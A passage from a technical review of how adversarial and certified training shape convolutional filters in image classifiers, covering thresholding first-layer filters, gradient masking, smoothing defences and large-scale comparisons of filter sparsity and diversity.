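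*Certified Training* compares three training methods on CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255. SABR, the method it introduces, applies intervals only to a small region around a perturbation that PGD has found. The table gives average shares of ReLUs over all layers and test images. A ReLU is unstable if, according to the interval calculation, it could be on or off within the budget.

| Training method | Inactive on the unaltered image | Inactive across the whole budget | Unstable |
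|---|---|---|---|
| Interval training | 73.8% | 73.2% | 1.2% |
| SABR | 64.1% | 62.0% | 3.7% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 63.5% | 19.3% | 65.5% |

SABR and adversarial training leave almost the same share of ReLUs inactive on unaltered images. They differ greatly in the number of unstable ReLUs, although intervals are loose for a PGD-trained network and overstate how many it has. This suggests that much of the extra inactivity under pure interval training comes from how the method computes its bound, and that robustness does not require that inactivity. *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (2023) supports this explanation, pointing out that the approximations used in certified training are much looser for unstable ReLUs than for ReLUs that are always on or always off.

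Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, penalized unstable ReLUs directly. They computed a lower bound l and an upper bound u for each ReLU's input and added −tanh(1 + u·l) to the loss. This term is low when both bounds have the same sign, so it favors ReLUs that are always on as much as ones that are always off. On MNIST, a strong version of the penalty cut the number of unstable ReLUs by 84% and made verification 65 times faster, while clean accuracy fell by one percentage point.

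On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, the penalty raised the accuracy that a verifier could prove within two minutes per image from 7.09% to 20.27%. But clean accuracy fell from 50.69% to 40.45%, and accuracy under PGD fell from 31.28% to 26.78%, so the network was probably less robust even though it was easier to verify.

It is unclear whether inactive ReLUs do any harm. Shi and colleagues argue that too many of them waste capacity. When they added batch normalization to every layer, which moves ReLU inputs back towards zero, fewer ReLUs were inactive. On CIFAR-10, the clean error fell from 57.1% to 53.8% and the certified error from 69.4% to 67.0%. However, *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024), a benchmark of certified training methods, reports the opposite pattern on MNIST with ε = 0.1. Two newer methods that combine intervals with PGD left more ReLUs inactive than pure interval training did,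 yet had higher clean and certified accuracy. With ε = 0.3, the same two methods kept more ReLUs active than pure interval training. The best share of active ReLUs seems to depend on the task and on ε.

None of these figures is a count of empty filters. A convolutional layer has a ReLU at every position of every feature map, so 74% of the ReLUs can be inactive on an average image even if every filter bank responds somewhere. A filter bank with large weights can also be inactive because its bias is strongly negative.

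Inactivity can still produce empty filters. If a filter bank is inactive at every position in every training image, the loss gives its weights no gradient, and any separate penalty on large weights will gradually shrink them to zero. The zeros would then come from the bias and the separate penalty rather than from the ℓ1 norm in the robust loss. Mao and colleagues trained with explicit ℓ1 regularization, so zero weights in their networks could have either cause.

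### Problems with extending the argument to deep networks

In adversarial training with PGD, the attacker chooses one perturbation for the whole image to raise the network's final loss, and there is no separate penalty for each filter bank. For a small ε, the loss rises by approximately ε times the ℓ1 norm of its gradient with respect to the pixels. That gradient depends on all the layers together, so the network can become more robust by changing how its layers combine, even if no filter becomes sparse.

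Even in the first layer, an attacker may be unable to cause the worst-case shift in neighbouring outputs at the same time. To lower the edge filter's output, the attacker darkens the left pixel and brightens the right one. But the right pixel is also the left pixel of the next position, where the attacker would need to darken it, so the full shift of 0.063 cannot occur at both positions. For the single-weight filter, however, darkening the entire image causes the worst-case shift at every position. The calculation for one position therefore overstates the edge filter's vulnerability.

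In deeper layers, the ℓ1 norm can greatly overestimate how much a filter's output can change, because the filter's inputs no longer change independently. Xiao and colleagues give an example in which an input z lies between 0 and 1, one unit computes 2 + z, another computes 2 − z, and the next layer adds the two. The sum is always 4, but interval arithmetic treats the units as independent and gives a range from 3 to 5. Setting either weight in the sum to zero would make the output depend on z, so sparsity would reduce robustness in this example.

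Wong and Kolter found that one output of a random network with four hidden layers could vary only from 1.81 to 1.85, while simple layer-by-layer bounds allowed a range from −11.68 to 13.47. PGD searches for actual perturbations, so adversarial training creates no pressure to reduce weights that affect only the loose bounds.

Perturbations can also change some channels more than others. If channel j can change by at most rⱼ, the interval penalty on a weight w applied to that channel is rⱼ|w|. A channel that barely responds to perturbations adds almost nothing to the penalty, even if the weights applied to it are large. If the first layer blocks most of the perturbation, the penalty does less to encourage sparsity in later layers.

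A layer could also reduce its ℓ1 norm by shrinking all its weights, but batch normalization would undo the effect, so the ratio of the ℓ1 norm to the spread of the outputs matters instead. Reducing this ratio can still favour zeros within a filter bank, but it doesn't explain why the whole bank would become zero.

Finally, the network still has to classify images, and one with only zero weights is perfectly stable but no better than guessing. In the benchmark by Mao and colleagues, pure interval training on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255 reached 48.51% clean accuracy, compared with 78.71% for adversarial training and 91.27% for standard training. They also found that at small perturbation budgets, the networks that interval training had constrained least had the best certified accuracy. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) adds that tight bounds require sufficiently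 wide layers, which is a reason not to empty too many channels.

There is little direct evidence that ordinary adversarial training makes weights sparse. Xiao and colleagues report that it often produces layers with many near-zero weights, but give no figures. Their verification results suggest that it leaves many unnecessary weights in place. For an adversarially trained MNIST network, their verifier could prove robustness for only 19% of images, even with an hour for each. After they added an ℓ1 penalty during training and set weights below 0.001 to zero, it succeeded on 89% within two minutes each, and clean accuracy fell only from 99.17% to 98.99%. These steps should have made less difference if adversarial training had already removed most of the unnecessary weights.

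### Which layers and budgets should produce zeros

The argument is strongest for the first layer under an ℓ∞ budget, where the attacker controls each input separately. Interval training extends it to every layer because it treats each layer's inputs as independent even when they are not.

| Training | First layer | Deeper layers |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ budget | Many zeros, few large weights per filter | No clear prediction |
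| Adversarial, ℓ2 budget | Smaller weights, but few exact zeros | No clear prediction |
| Certified with intervals, ℓ∞ budget | Many zeros | Many zeros and inactive ReLUs |

The ℓ2 prediction for deeper layers is uncertain because the linear theory may not apply there. *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* (2018) finds that sparsity does not affect ℓ2 robustness in linear classifiers, but that this result does not hold for nonlinear networks.

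A layer can have many zero weights but low filter sparsity, because an ℓ1 penalty acts on each weight separately. If half the weights in a layer were zero at random, only 0.2% of its 3×3 filters would be entirely zero. Even with 90% zeros, the share would be 39%. Whole filters are more likely to disappear when an input channel is useless to a filter bank, since all nine weights for that channel are then unnecessary. The first layer has only three colour channels or a single grey one, so its filters are more likely to keep one or two large weights. Such filters would lower the variance entropy but not count as sparse.

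Both predictions for the first layer fit results on MNIST, where ℓ∞ training produces thresholding filters with one dominant weight and ℓ2 training does not. In deeper layers, Gavrikov and Keuper found fewer empty filters in robust models than in standard ones, so the ℓ1 argument does not extend to every layer.

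## The first layer: filters that threshold or smooth the image

Training against ℓ∞ attacks penalizes the ℓ1 norm, which should leave many zeros in the first layer. In a well-known example, Mądry and colleagues inspected two robust MNIST networks that differed only in their random initial weights. Because the images are grey, each of the 32 output channels in the first layer has a single 5×5 filter. In each network, only three of the 32 filters have any effect, and each of those three has a single non-zero weight. In a standard network of the same design, no filters stood out in this way.

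By the weight measures, this layer is highly degenerate. Its filter sparsity is 29/32, or 0.91. The three remaining filters can vary in at most two directions, so the variance entropy is at most log₁₀ 2, or 0.30, while the maximum for 5×5 filters is 1.40. Yet the better of the two networks kept more than 89% accuracy under attacks that could change every pixel by 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

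### How a thresholding filter blocks perturbations

A filter with one non-zero weight α multiplies the image by α and may shift it by a pixel or two. After the layer adds a bias of −β and applies the ReLU, a pixel with value x becomes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha x - \beta)$$

For positive α and β, this is zero for every x up to the cutoff t = β/α. An attacker who can change x by at most ε cannot push it past the cutoff if x + ε ≤ t. The filter therefore ignores every allowed change to pixels with values up to t − ε. (Mądry and colleagues give the limit as β − ε, which is the case α = 1.)

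With ε = 0.3, α = 1 and β = 0.3, an attacker can raise a black pixel from 0 to at most 0.3, which leaves the output at zero. Most of an MNIST image is black background, so this one filter blocks the attack over most of the image. It does not protect the white strokes, because lowering a white pixel from 1 to 0.7 lowers the output from 0.7 to 0.4.

A second filter with the same weight but a cutoff of 0.7 solves this problem. The next layer can subtract the second feature map from the first:

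$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.3)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.7)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } x\le 0.3\\ x-0.3 & \text{if } 0.3<x<0.7\\ 0.4 & \text{if } x\ge 0.7\end{cases}$$

Above 0.7, both maps rise and fall together, so the changes cancel. The table shows what an attacker with ε = 0.3 can do to three pixels.

| Original pixel | Range under attack | Map with cutoff 0.3 | Map with cutoff 0.7 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
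| Black (0) | 0 to 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mid-grey (0.5) | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.4 |
| White (1) | 0.7 to 1 | 0.4 to 0.7 | 0 to 0.3 | 0.4 |

The two filters have identical weights and differ only in their biases, which none of the weight measures take into account, so their orthogonality score is 0. On an image with only black and white pixels, their feature maps are also proportional, so they count as redundant by their activations too. But the repetition is useful, because without the first map an attacker could make white pixels look black, and without the second, white pixels would lose their protection.

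Mądry and colleagues report that the three useful filters produce copies of the image with different cutoffs, which this subtraction needs, but they do not report whether the second layer performs it. In the second layer, only the filters that read these three copies matter. Their weights are fairly sparse and cover a much wider range of values than those in the standard network.

### Why photographs get less protection

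The pair of cutoffs fully protects a pixel only if the attacker cannot move it into the sloping part between 0.3 and 0.7. At ε = 0.3, this holds only for pixels that are exactly black or white. A pixel of 0.05 can rise to 0.35, which changes the output by only 0.05. A mid-grey pixel has no protection, since the attacker can move the difference anywhere between its lowest and highest values. This matters little for MNIST, whose images are nearly black and white, but it matters more for photographs, which contain many shades in between.

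The usual perturbation limit ε for colour photographs is much smaller, so a network could try to preserve shades of grey by using more cutoffs. Suppose it rounded brightness to nine levels. Pixels in the middle of a level would be safe, but an attacker could push any pixel within ε of one of the eight cutoffs across it. At ε = 8/255, each cutoff exposes a band 16/255 wide, and the eight bands together cover half the brightness range. Crossing a cutoff also changes the output by 0.125, which is about four times ε. A single cutoff would expose only 6% of the range, but it would reduce the photograph to pure black and white.

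Thresholding works best when the pixel values that matter are far apart. In photographs they often aren't, so the network has to lose some detail to gain protection against adversarial perturbations.

### Thresholds can hide successful attacks

Maini and colleagues trained networks of the same design on MNIST against ℓ∞, ℓ2 or ℓ1 attacks. Many first-layer filters had a single non-zero weight after ℓ∞ training but not after ℓ2 or ℓ1 training, as expected from the penalties for the three budgets. The training used no separate penalty on large weights, so such a penalty cannot explain the zeros.

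Against some attacks not used in its training, the network with thresholding filters was much less robust than it looked. The table compares PGD with two attacks that use the network's decisions instead of gradients. The ℓ2 budget was 2.0 and the ℓ1 budget was 10.

| Trained against | PGD, ℓ2 | Boundary Attack, ℓ2 | PGD, ℓ1 | Pointwise Attack, ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 68.8% | 18.2% | 61.8% | 5.3% |
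| ℓ2 | 69.2% | 81.4% | 51.1% | 83.3% |
| ℓ1 | 38.7% | 62.1% | 74.6% | 89.1% |

PGD is the stronger attack in each pair for the ℓ2-trained and ℓ1-trained networks, but the much weaker one for the ℓ∞-trained network, which is a sign of gradient masking.

The thresholds could explain this. An ℓ1 budget of 10 allows an attacker to turn ten black pixels white, which would take them far past any cutoff. But a small change to a black pixel has no effect on the output, so the gradient there is zero and gives PGD no direction in which to change the pixel. PGD can therefore miss a weakness that an attack trying large changes directly could find. Under the ℓ∞ budget used in training, no black pixel can pass the cutoff, so the thresholds do protect the network.

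Maini and colleagues also trained networks against all three kinds of attack at once. With their own training method, they reduced the number of thresholding filters by changing the relative step sizes of the three attacks, and accuracy under the Pointwise Attack also improved. For two simpler methods, they had to strengthen the ℓ1 attack or stop training early, and again the networks with fewer sparse filters did better. But they caution that the number of such filters is not consistently related to gradient masking or final accuracy. The filters and the masking tend to occur together, and nobody in these experiments removed the filters alone to test whether the masking would disappear.

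### Similar filters in networks for colour images

The first layers of robust CIFAR networks show a similar but less extreme pattern. Gavrikov and Keuper found that many of their filters only compute a weighted sum of the colour channels at one pixel, while standard models have the usual variety of filters. The difference is specific to the first layer and disappears when the second layer's filters are added to the comparison.

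Gavrikov and Keuper suggest that these filters also act as thresholds when a ReLU follows. For weights w on the three colour channels and a bias of −β, the output stays at zero under every allowed perturbation if

$$w_R x_R + w_G x_G + w_B x_B \;\le\; \beta - \epsilon\,(|w_R| + |w_G| + |w_B|)$$

Such filters have more options on colour images than on grey ones. With weights of 1 on red and −1 on blue, the weighted sum is zero for any grey pixel, however bright. A β of 2ε, or about 0.063, is then enough to block all changes to grey pixels. But this feature map contains no information about the brightness of grey areas, so another filter has to supply it, and an attacker can target that filter instead.

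As evidence, Gavrikov and Keuper plotted the activations of randomly selected filter banks from one robust WideResNet for a cat image with and without a perturbation. The perturbation vanished from the cat in some feature maps and from the background or foreground in others. This shows that the filters can block perturbations, but not how much of the network's robustness depends on them. The weight pattern is much better established than the explanation, because it appears across many architectures and training methods.

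The gradient masking seen on MNIST does not seem to occur on CIFAR-10. When Maini and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network against ℓ∞ attacks, its accuracy was 16.5% under ℓ1 PGD and 49.6% under the Pointwise Attack. PGD was also slightly stronger than the Boundary Attack under the ℓ2 budget. These results are consistent with the idea that thresholds leave fewer flat regions in photographs, although Maini and colleagues did not inspect this network's filters.

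Filters with one large central weight can also arise without an attacker. In *Dropping Pixels for Adversarial Robustness*, Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019) trained a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 images with a random 90% of the pixel values set to zero. The first-layer filters had large values only in the centre. When the share of dropped values varied randomly between 0% and 100%, the network learned a mixture of these and ordinary filters.

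The likely reason is that an edge filter compares two neighbouring pixels, and both survive only 1% of the time. In another 18% of cases only one survives, and its brightness produces a response that looks like an edge. It is safer for the first layer to pass on single pixels and leave the comparison to later layers. Adversarial training may favour centred filters for a related reason, since an ℓ∞ attacker also makes small differences between neighbours unreliable.

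Hosseini and colleagues report that their networks were more robust to ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ0 attacks, where ℓ0 limits the number of changed values. But the networks also dropped random pixel values at test time, which makes attacks harder to construct, so we cannot tell from these tests whether the centred filters contributed anything.

### Smoother filters in ImageNet networks

Gavrikov and Keuper expected the same pattern in the first layers of ImageNet models, but left those layers out because their filters are larger. In *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) examined such layers and found a different pattern. They compared standard and robust versions of three architectures, using ℓ2 training at ε = 3 for the robust versions. The robust first-layer filters were smoother and less diverse. For example, many of the standard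 AlexNet's edge detectors were colourful, while those of the robust AlexNet were often black and white.

To quantify smoothness, they used total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring values. These are the averages over the convolutional layers of each network:

| Architecture | Standard | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 110.20 | 63.59 |
| GoogLeNet | 36.53 | 22.79 |
| ResNet-50 | 18.35 | 19.96 |

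The ResNet-50 is an exception, since its robust version has slightly rougher filters on average. Total variation also falls when all the weights shrink, so the lower values for the other two networks don't prove by themselves that the filters have smoother shapes. Pictures of the filters are better evidence for the first layer.

The norm used to limit the attack may explain why these filters are smooth rather than concentrated in one weight. A filter with a single weight of 1 and a filter with nine weights of 1/9 both output the brightness of an evenly lit patch. An ℓ∞ attacker can shift either output by ε, so smoothing brings no advantage. An ℓ2 attacker can shift the first by ε but the second by only ε/3, because the Euclidean norm of its weights is 1/3. Training against ℓ2 attacks could therefore favor spreading the weights out. This remains a guess, because the ImageNet and CIFAR comparisons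 also differ in their images and filter sizes.

Chen and colleagues then tested whether the smooth filters remove noise. They added mild Gaussian noise to images that both versions of AlexNet classified correctly and measured the total variation of the feature maps. In the first layer, most of the standard network's feature maps became rougher, while the robust network's barely changed. The robust network's feature maps were also more stable in the third and fifth convolutional layers, but Chen and colleagues conclude that most of the noise removal happens early in the network.

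However, an adversarial perturbation can survive smoothing that reduces random noise. Averaging nine pixels with independent noise cuts the noise to a third, but if an attacker brightens all nine by ε, the average rises by the full ε. The noise test shows that the filters block fine-grained changes, but an attacker can choose coarser ones.

Removing noise in the first layer also does not guarantee good results on corrupted images. Averaged over 15 common types of corruption, the robust AlexNet was more accurate than the standard one (44.9% compared with 35.1%), but the robust GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 were less accurate than their standard versions. Many of these corruptions are not noise, so this is a weak test of the filters.

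### Building thresholds into a network

If thresholding filters cause robustness, building them into a network should make it more robust. Mądry and colleagues tested this on MNIST by building the features of their robust networks into new networks by hand, without adversarial training. These features included the first-layer thresholds, sparse second-layer filters, and strongly uneven biases for the ten digits in the output layer. A simple PGD attack could fool the resulting networks on every test image.

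Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, had more success. They started with a theoretical model of black-and-white images, in which each of d pixels is either −1 or +1. The two classes have opposite patterns, and each pixel matches the pattern of its class slightly more often than not. With suitable settings, a linear classifier can learn to separate the classes from a single training image. Under an ℓ∞ attack, any linear classifier needs a number of images that grows at least in proportion to

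$$\frac{\epsilon^2 d}{\log d}$$

With a threshold at zero, one training image is enough again. As long as ε is below 1, no attack can change the sign of a pixel, so rounding every value to −1 or +1 restores the original image exactly.

Schmidt and colleagues also analyse a model where the pixel values follow a normal distribution around the class average. This leaves no empty gap for a threshold, and they prove that every learning method needs many more images for robustness. The contrast between the two models matches the difference between MNIST and photographs.

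The experiments used an MNIST network whose first layer was replaced with two fixed channels, ReLU(x − ε) and ReLU(x − (1 − ε)). At ε = 0.3, the cutoffs are 0.3 and 0.7, as in the example above. The networks needed far fewer training images to reach a given robust accuracy. With cutoffs of 0.1 and 0.9, even ordinary training gave nearly the best robustness known at the time for ε = 0.1. The original first layer could have learned the same two channels, so the change only reduced what the network could represent. On CIFAR-10, fixed thresholds made no significant difference.

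Schmidt and colleagues tested their networks with PGD, using 20 steps from a random start. This is a reasonable test for budgets up to the lower cutoff, because perturbations that small cannot push black pixels past the cutoff. For larger budgets, PGD could miss successful attacks. At ε = 0.2 and a cutoff of 0.1, the random start puts only about a quarter of the black pixels above the cutoff, and the gradient for the rest is zero.

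It isn't clear why one group succeeded without adversarial training and the other failed, but the perturbation size ε may be one reason. Mądry and colleagues designed their robust networks for ε = 0.3, where an attack on a white pixel lowers the map with the lower cutoff from 0.7 to 0.4, a drop of 43%. With ε = 0.1 and a cutoff of 0.1, the map drops from 0.9 to 0.8, or 11%. The next layer can cancel these changes by subtracting the second map, but ordinary training doesn't specifically reward this. If so, the thresholds are only part of the defence, and the later layers have to learn how to use them.

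### A first layer with large filters and pooling

Suresh, Nayak and Kalyani (2025), in *First Line of Defense*, designed a first layer almost the opposite of the one that robust training produces. In a 20-layer ResNet for CIFAR-10, they enlarged the first layer's filters from 3×3 to 15×15, increased its output channels from 16 to 256, and added max-pooling, which replaces each activation with the largest one in a 5×5 neighbourhood. They left the rest of the network nearly unchanged and trained only on unaltered images.

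Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 12.41% to 55.14%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.26% to 83.09%. The next table shows how much each change contributed, measured with PGD in separate runs.

| Changes to the first layer | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.26% | 27.22% |
| More channels | 91.16% | 29.91% |
| Max-pooling | 88.35% | 45.37% |
| Larger filters | 85.68% | 45.54% |
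| Larger filters and more channels | 86.64% | 40.12% |
| More channels and max-pooling | 89.72% | 49.92% |
| Larger filters and max-pooling | 80.99% | 51.71% |
| All three | 83.09% | 59.93% |

Using 16 times as many filter banks made little difference on its own and reduced robustness when combined only with larger filters. It helped more when pooling was present. How the layer combines neighbouring pixels therefore matters more than how many filters it has.

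The attacks in these tests were weak in that their perturbation budget was only 1/255, an eighth of the usual budget for CIFAR-10. The best networks on RobustBench keep more than 70% accuracy at 8/255. Suresh and colleagues compare their design favourably with an adversarially trained network that reached 36.47% under AutoAttack at 1/255, but that network is a poor representative of adversarial training because it was trained on single-step attacks of 8/255 and had a clean accuracy of only 70.31%.

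The modified networks also show signs of gradient masking. PGD with 40 steps should be at least as strong as the single-step fast gradient sign method. But the modified ResNet kept 59.98% accuracy under PGD and 59.56% under the single-step method, and the same reversal occurred in the modified versions of three other architectures on CIFAR images. Either the gradients were misleading or the PGD settings were poor. AutoAttack, which includes an attack without gradients, lowered the ResNet's accuracy by another five points. The improvement over the unmodified network is far larger than those five points, so much of it is probably real at this small perturbation budget. An attack designed for the new layer would be a better test.

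On ImageNet, the new layer was not enough by itself, so Suresh and colleagues combined it with adversarial training that used one PGD step at 4/255. A ResNet-50 with the layer then reached 52.95% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 1.05% for an unmodified ResNet-50 given the same training. The unmodified network still had 42.36% accuracy under the fast gradient sign method, which suggests that it had learned to resist only single-step attacks. Mądry and colleagues saw an extreme version of this on CIFAR-10, where a network trained on single-step attacks had 90.9% accuracy against them and 0.0% against PGD. The new first layer may have prevented this failure, which would be useful, but the 52-point gap is then little evidence of how much protection the layer adds to adversarial training that works properly.

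### Noise and smoothing in front of the network

The noise-and-smoothing method of Stalder and colleagues processes the image before it reaches the first layer and leaves the layer itself unchanged. It adds strong Gaussian noise to every pixel, with a standard deviation of 0.18 (about 46 brightness levels), and then applies a bilateral filter many times. This filter replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, giving more weight to those that are nearby and similar in brightness, so it smooths flat areas while preserving edges.

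Stalder and colleagues first tested the two parts on a small CIFAR-10 network without adversarial training, at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03. An ordinary attack can fail against random noise simply because the noise differs each time, so they also used a version of PGD that averages the gradient over several draws.

| Processing or training | Clean accuracy | Ordinary attack | Attack averaged over noise |
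|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Smoothing | 69.0% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| Noise | 68.5% | 25.5% | 12.0% |
| Noise, then smoothing | 67.9% | 36.5% | 18.9% |
| Noise, then more smoothing at test time | 67.4% | 47.3% | 30.8% |
| A fast form of adversarial training, no processing | 71.0% | 48.1% | 40.3% |

Smoothing alone gave almost no protection, which is a reason not to infer too much from the smooth filters of robust ImageNet networks. It helped only when applied after the noise. The best combination seemed to match adversarial training under the ordinary attack but scored almost ten points lower under the averaged attack.

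Even the averaged attack was fairly weak, because it used only two draws of the noise per step. With noise this strong, two draws give a rough estimate of the average gradient, and more draws might lower the accuracy further. The ordinary attack took only ten steps.

The method also improved adversarially trained networks, but again by less under stronger attacks. For a small WideResNet, it raised accuracy under standard AutoAttack from 58.28% to 67.24%. Accuracy with the method fell to 62.36% under the version of AutoAttack for randomized defences, which removed more than half of the gain. A larger WideResNet with longer training kept more of its gain. Its accuracy rose from 64.40% to 73.08% under the standard version and to 70.9% under the stronger one.

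Stalder and colleagues acknowledge that gradient masking in the bilateral filter may account for part of the improvement. They built an attack that leaves out the noise and computes its gradients on the smoothed image. Against this attack, the networks lost their especially large advantage at budgets above 8/255, although some improvement remained.

How much smoothing helps also depends on the images. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of about 4/255, smoothing alone raised accuracy under the ordinary attack from 10.9% to 27.0%. Noise alone raised it to 38.2%, and adding smoothing brought no further gain.

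## Deeper layers: more varied filters in robust networks

The largest comparison of filter weights, by Gavrikov and Keuper, includes 71 robust models from the ℓ∞ leaderboards of RobustBench. These models cover 13 architectures and contain 615,863,744 filters of size 3×3. They found that, beyond the first layer, the robust models had fewer empty filters, more varied filter shapes and more orthogonal filter banks than standard models of the same architectures. Gavrikov and Keuper released the filters as *CNN-Filter-DB-Robust* (2022), a public 16.1 GB dataset.

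The table gives averages for each dataset. The last row measures how far the filter shapes of robust and standard models differ.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 filters per model | 9.1 million | 9.3 million | 2.0 million |
| Clean accuracy, standard models | 92.2% | 72.7% | 78.5% |
| Clean accuracy, robust models | 86.9% | 62.2% | 60.7% |
| Robust accuracy, robust models | 56.7% | 29.0% | 30.8% |
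| Divergence in filter shape | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.01 |

### How filter shapes differ

One principal component accounted for 67% of the variance in the standard models' pooled filters. The robust models had almost the same nine components, but the variance was spread more evenly across them. The filters in both groups therefore combine nearly the same basic patterns, but in different proportions.

The divergence in the table comes from a more detailed comparison:

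1. Remove the sparse filters and divide every other filter by its largest absolute weight, so that only its shape matters.
2. Compute one set of nine components from all the filters together.
3. Write each filter as a weighted sum of these components. The weights in this sum are called coefficients.
4. For each component i, make a histogram of the coefficients in robust models (Pᵢ) and another for standard models (Qᵢ).
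5. Measure how far the two histograms differ, and add up the results, weighting each component by its share of the variance aᵢ.

$$D = \sum_{i=1}^{9} a_i \sum_x \big(P_i(x) - Q_i(x)\big)\,\log\frac{P_i(x)}{Q_i(x)}$$

D is zero if the histograms are identical. For two bell curves of equal width, D (with natural logarithms) is the squared distance between their centres, measured in standard deviations. The values in the table would then correspond to shifts of 0.74 standard deviations on CIFAR-10, 0.4 on CIFAR-100 and 0.1 on ImageNet. D doesn't show which group is more varied, so other measures are needed to determine that.

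Gavrikov and Keuper also divided each network into ten parts by depth. Apart from the first layer, the two groups differed little until late in the network. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the difference peaked in the last fifth. On ImageNet it peaked in the eighth part and was minimal after that.

Gavrikov and Keuper plotted random filters from the last convolutional layer of a standard WideResNet-34-10 for CIFAR-10 and of a robust version. Most of the standard network's filters look like simple blurs, while the robust network's have more complex shapes. The plots cover only one pair of networks, but Gavrikov and Keuper saw the same contrast in several deeper layers.

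### Sparsity, entropy and orthogonality by depth

The three weight measures also favour the robust models, especially in deeper layers:

| Measure | Standard models | Robust models |
|---|---|---|
| Filter sparsity | Varies widely between layers | Lower and less variable, with exceptions in the first layer and the deepest CIFAR-10 layers |
| Variance entropy | Falls in deeper layers | Starts to fall later and falls less |
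| Orthogonality | Rises at first, then falls | Rises almost steadily until the last tenth of the network |

All of these differences shrink from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 to ImageNet. Gavrikov and Keuper call the ImageNet results less conclusive because the standard models already score close to the best possible values and the sample is small. Judging by the total number of filters and the averages per model, only about five of the 71 models were trained on ImageNet.

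Their earlier study, *CNN Filter DB*, found a clearer difference on ImageNet. The robust models had higher variance entropy at every depth and almost no sparse filters in deeper layers, where the standard models had some. But that study compared a few robust models with a large collection of standard ones, which had many different architectures. Some of the difference may have come from the architectures, so the later comparison is more informative despite its small sample.

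### The occupied-capacity hypothesis

Gavrikov and Keuper suggest that the harder task of resisting attacks uses capacity that would otherwise degenerate. A richer dataset should have the same effect without adversarial training. If so, standard ImageNet models would already have few degenerate filters, and adversarial training could improve them only slightly.

The sparsity results fit this explanation, since standard models have fewer near-zero filters on the harder datasets. The comparison between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 is especially useful because the datasets have the same number of images and the models are about the same size. ImageNet is harder to interpret because its models have less than a quarter as many 3×3 filters, so they may have little surplus for that reason alone. The perturbation budget is also smaller.

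The entropy results fit less well with the idea that a harder task keeps filters varied. If it did, both robust and standard CIFAR-100 models should have had at least as much variance entropy as their CIFAR-10 counterparts. In deeper layers, however, robust CIFAR-100 models had lower entropy than robust CIFAR-10 models, while the standard models for the two datasets did not clearly differ. The entropy gap between robust and standard models therefore seems to shrink on CIFAR-100 because the robust models' filters become less varied. These results also conflict with *CNN Filter DB*, where standard networks with identical settings had less varied filters on CIFAR-10 than on CIFAR-100.

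The hypothesis also predicts that on any one dataset, the gap between robust and standard models grows with the size of the network. Gavrikov and Keuper do not report this test, although they ask whether the dataset or the surplus capacity is the cause. The public filters would allow at least a rough version of the test.

### Weaknesses of the comparison

Some of the robust models used additional training images, but none of the standard models that Gavrikov and Keuper trained did. They hypothesize that richer data reduces degeneration, so the extra images could explain part of the difference.

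Each architecture also had only one standard model, even when several robust models shared that architecture. Random variation between training runs is probably not a serious problem for the CIFAR results. In *CNN Filter DB*, Gavrikov and Keuper retrained networks on CIFAR-10 from different random weights and measured the divergence between runs in a similar way. It was below 0.00053 for a ResNet-9 and below 0.026 for MobileNet v2, compared with 0.55 between robust and standard models. But the ImageNet divergence of 0.01 is small enough that random variation could matter.

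A larger problem is that pooling the filters partly undoes the matching of architectures. If ten robust models share an architecture, that architecture contributes ten sets of filters to the robust pool but only one to the standard pool. Gavrikov and Keuper do not mention a correction for this. The 67% figure and the divergences may therefore partly reflect the different mix of architectures in the two pools. Comparing each robust model with its standard counterpart and then averaging the differences would avoid this.

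The training recipes differed as well. Gavrikov and Keuper first trained their own ImageNet baselines, but these performed poorly, so they replaced them with models from timm, a library of pretrained networks. *How Do Training Methods Influence the Utilization of Vision Models?* (Gavrikov, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2024) found that modern recipes, including some from timm, make a ResNet-50 rely more on its early layers and less on its deeper ones. A difference between a timm model and a robust model may therefore come from the recipe rather than from training on attacks.

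Weight decay could affect the sparsity results even more directly. It shrinks every weight by a small percentage at each training step, unless the loss gradient offsets this. With plain gradient descent, a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0005, a weight that has no effect on the loss shrinks by 0.005% per step. It takes about 92,000 steps to fall to a hundredth of its original size, or 46,000 with twice the weight decay. So networks with the same surplus can have very different filter sparsity. Gavrikov and Keuper do not give the weight decay of their baselines, and the robust models come from many research groups with their own settings.

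Even with identical weight decay, the difference could have another explanation. A standard network often fits nearly all its training images by the end of training, so the loss gradients are small and weight decay can shrink many of the weights. Under adversarial training, the loss usually stays higher and its gradients keep changing the weights. Some filters might therefore not shrink to zero even if they aren't useful to the network.

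There may also be a bias in the opposite direction, because the robust models include at least one from a paper on pruning, which deliberately removes weights. If that model was pruned, it would make the robust group look sparser.

The CIFAR difference is large and appears in several measures, so these problems probably don't explain all of it. But they make its size uncertain and leave little basis for a conclusion about ImageNet. A better test would be to train each architecture several times with the same images, weight decay and number of steps, changing only the perturbation budget.

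### Small networks show shrinking weights

Several studies of small networks found that adversarial training makes weights sparser. In *A Study on the Uncertainty of Convolutional Layers in Deep Neural Networks*, Shen, Chen and Wang (2020) trained LeNet, an early network with two convolutional layers, on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Adversarial training made most weights in the first layer smaller, while a few stayed the same or grew. The same pattern sometimes appeared in the second layer.

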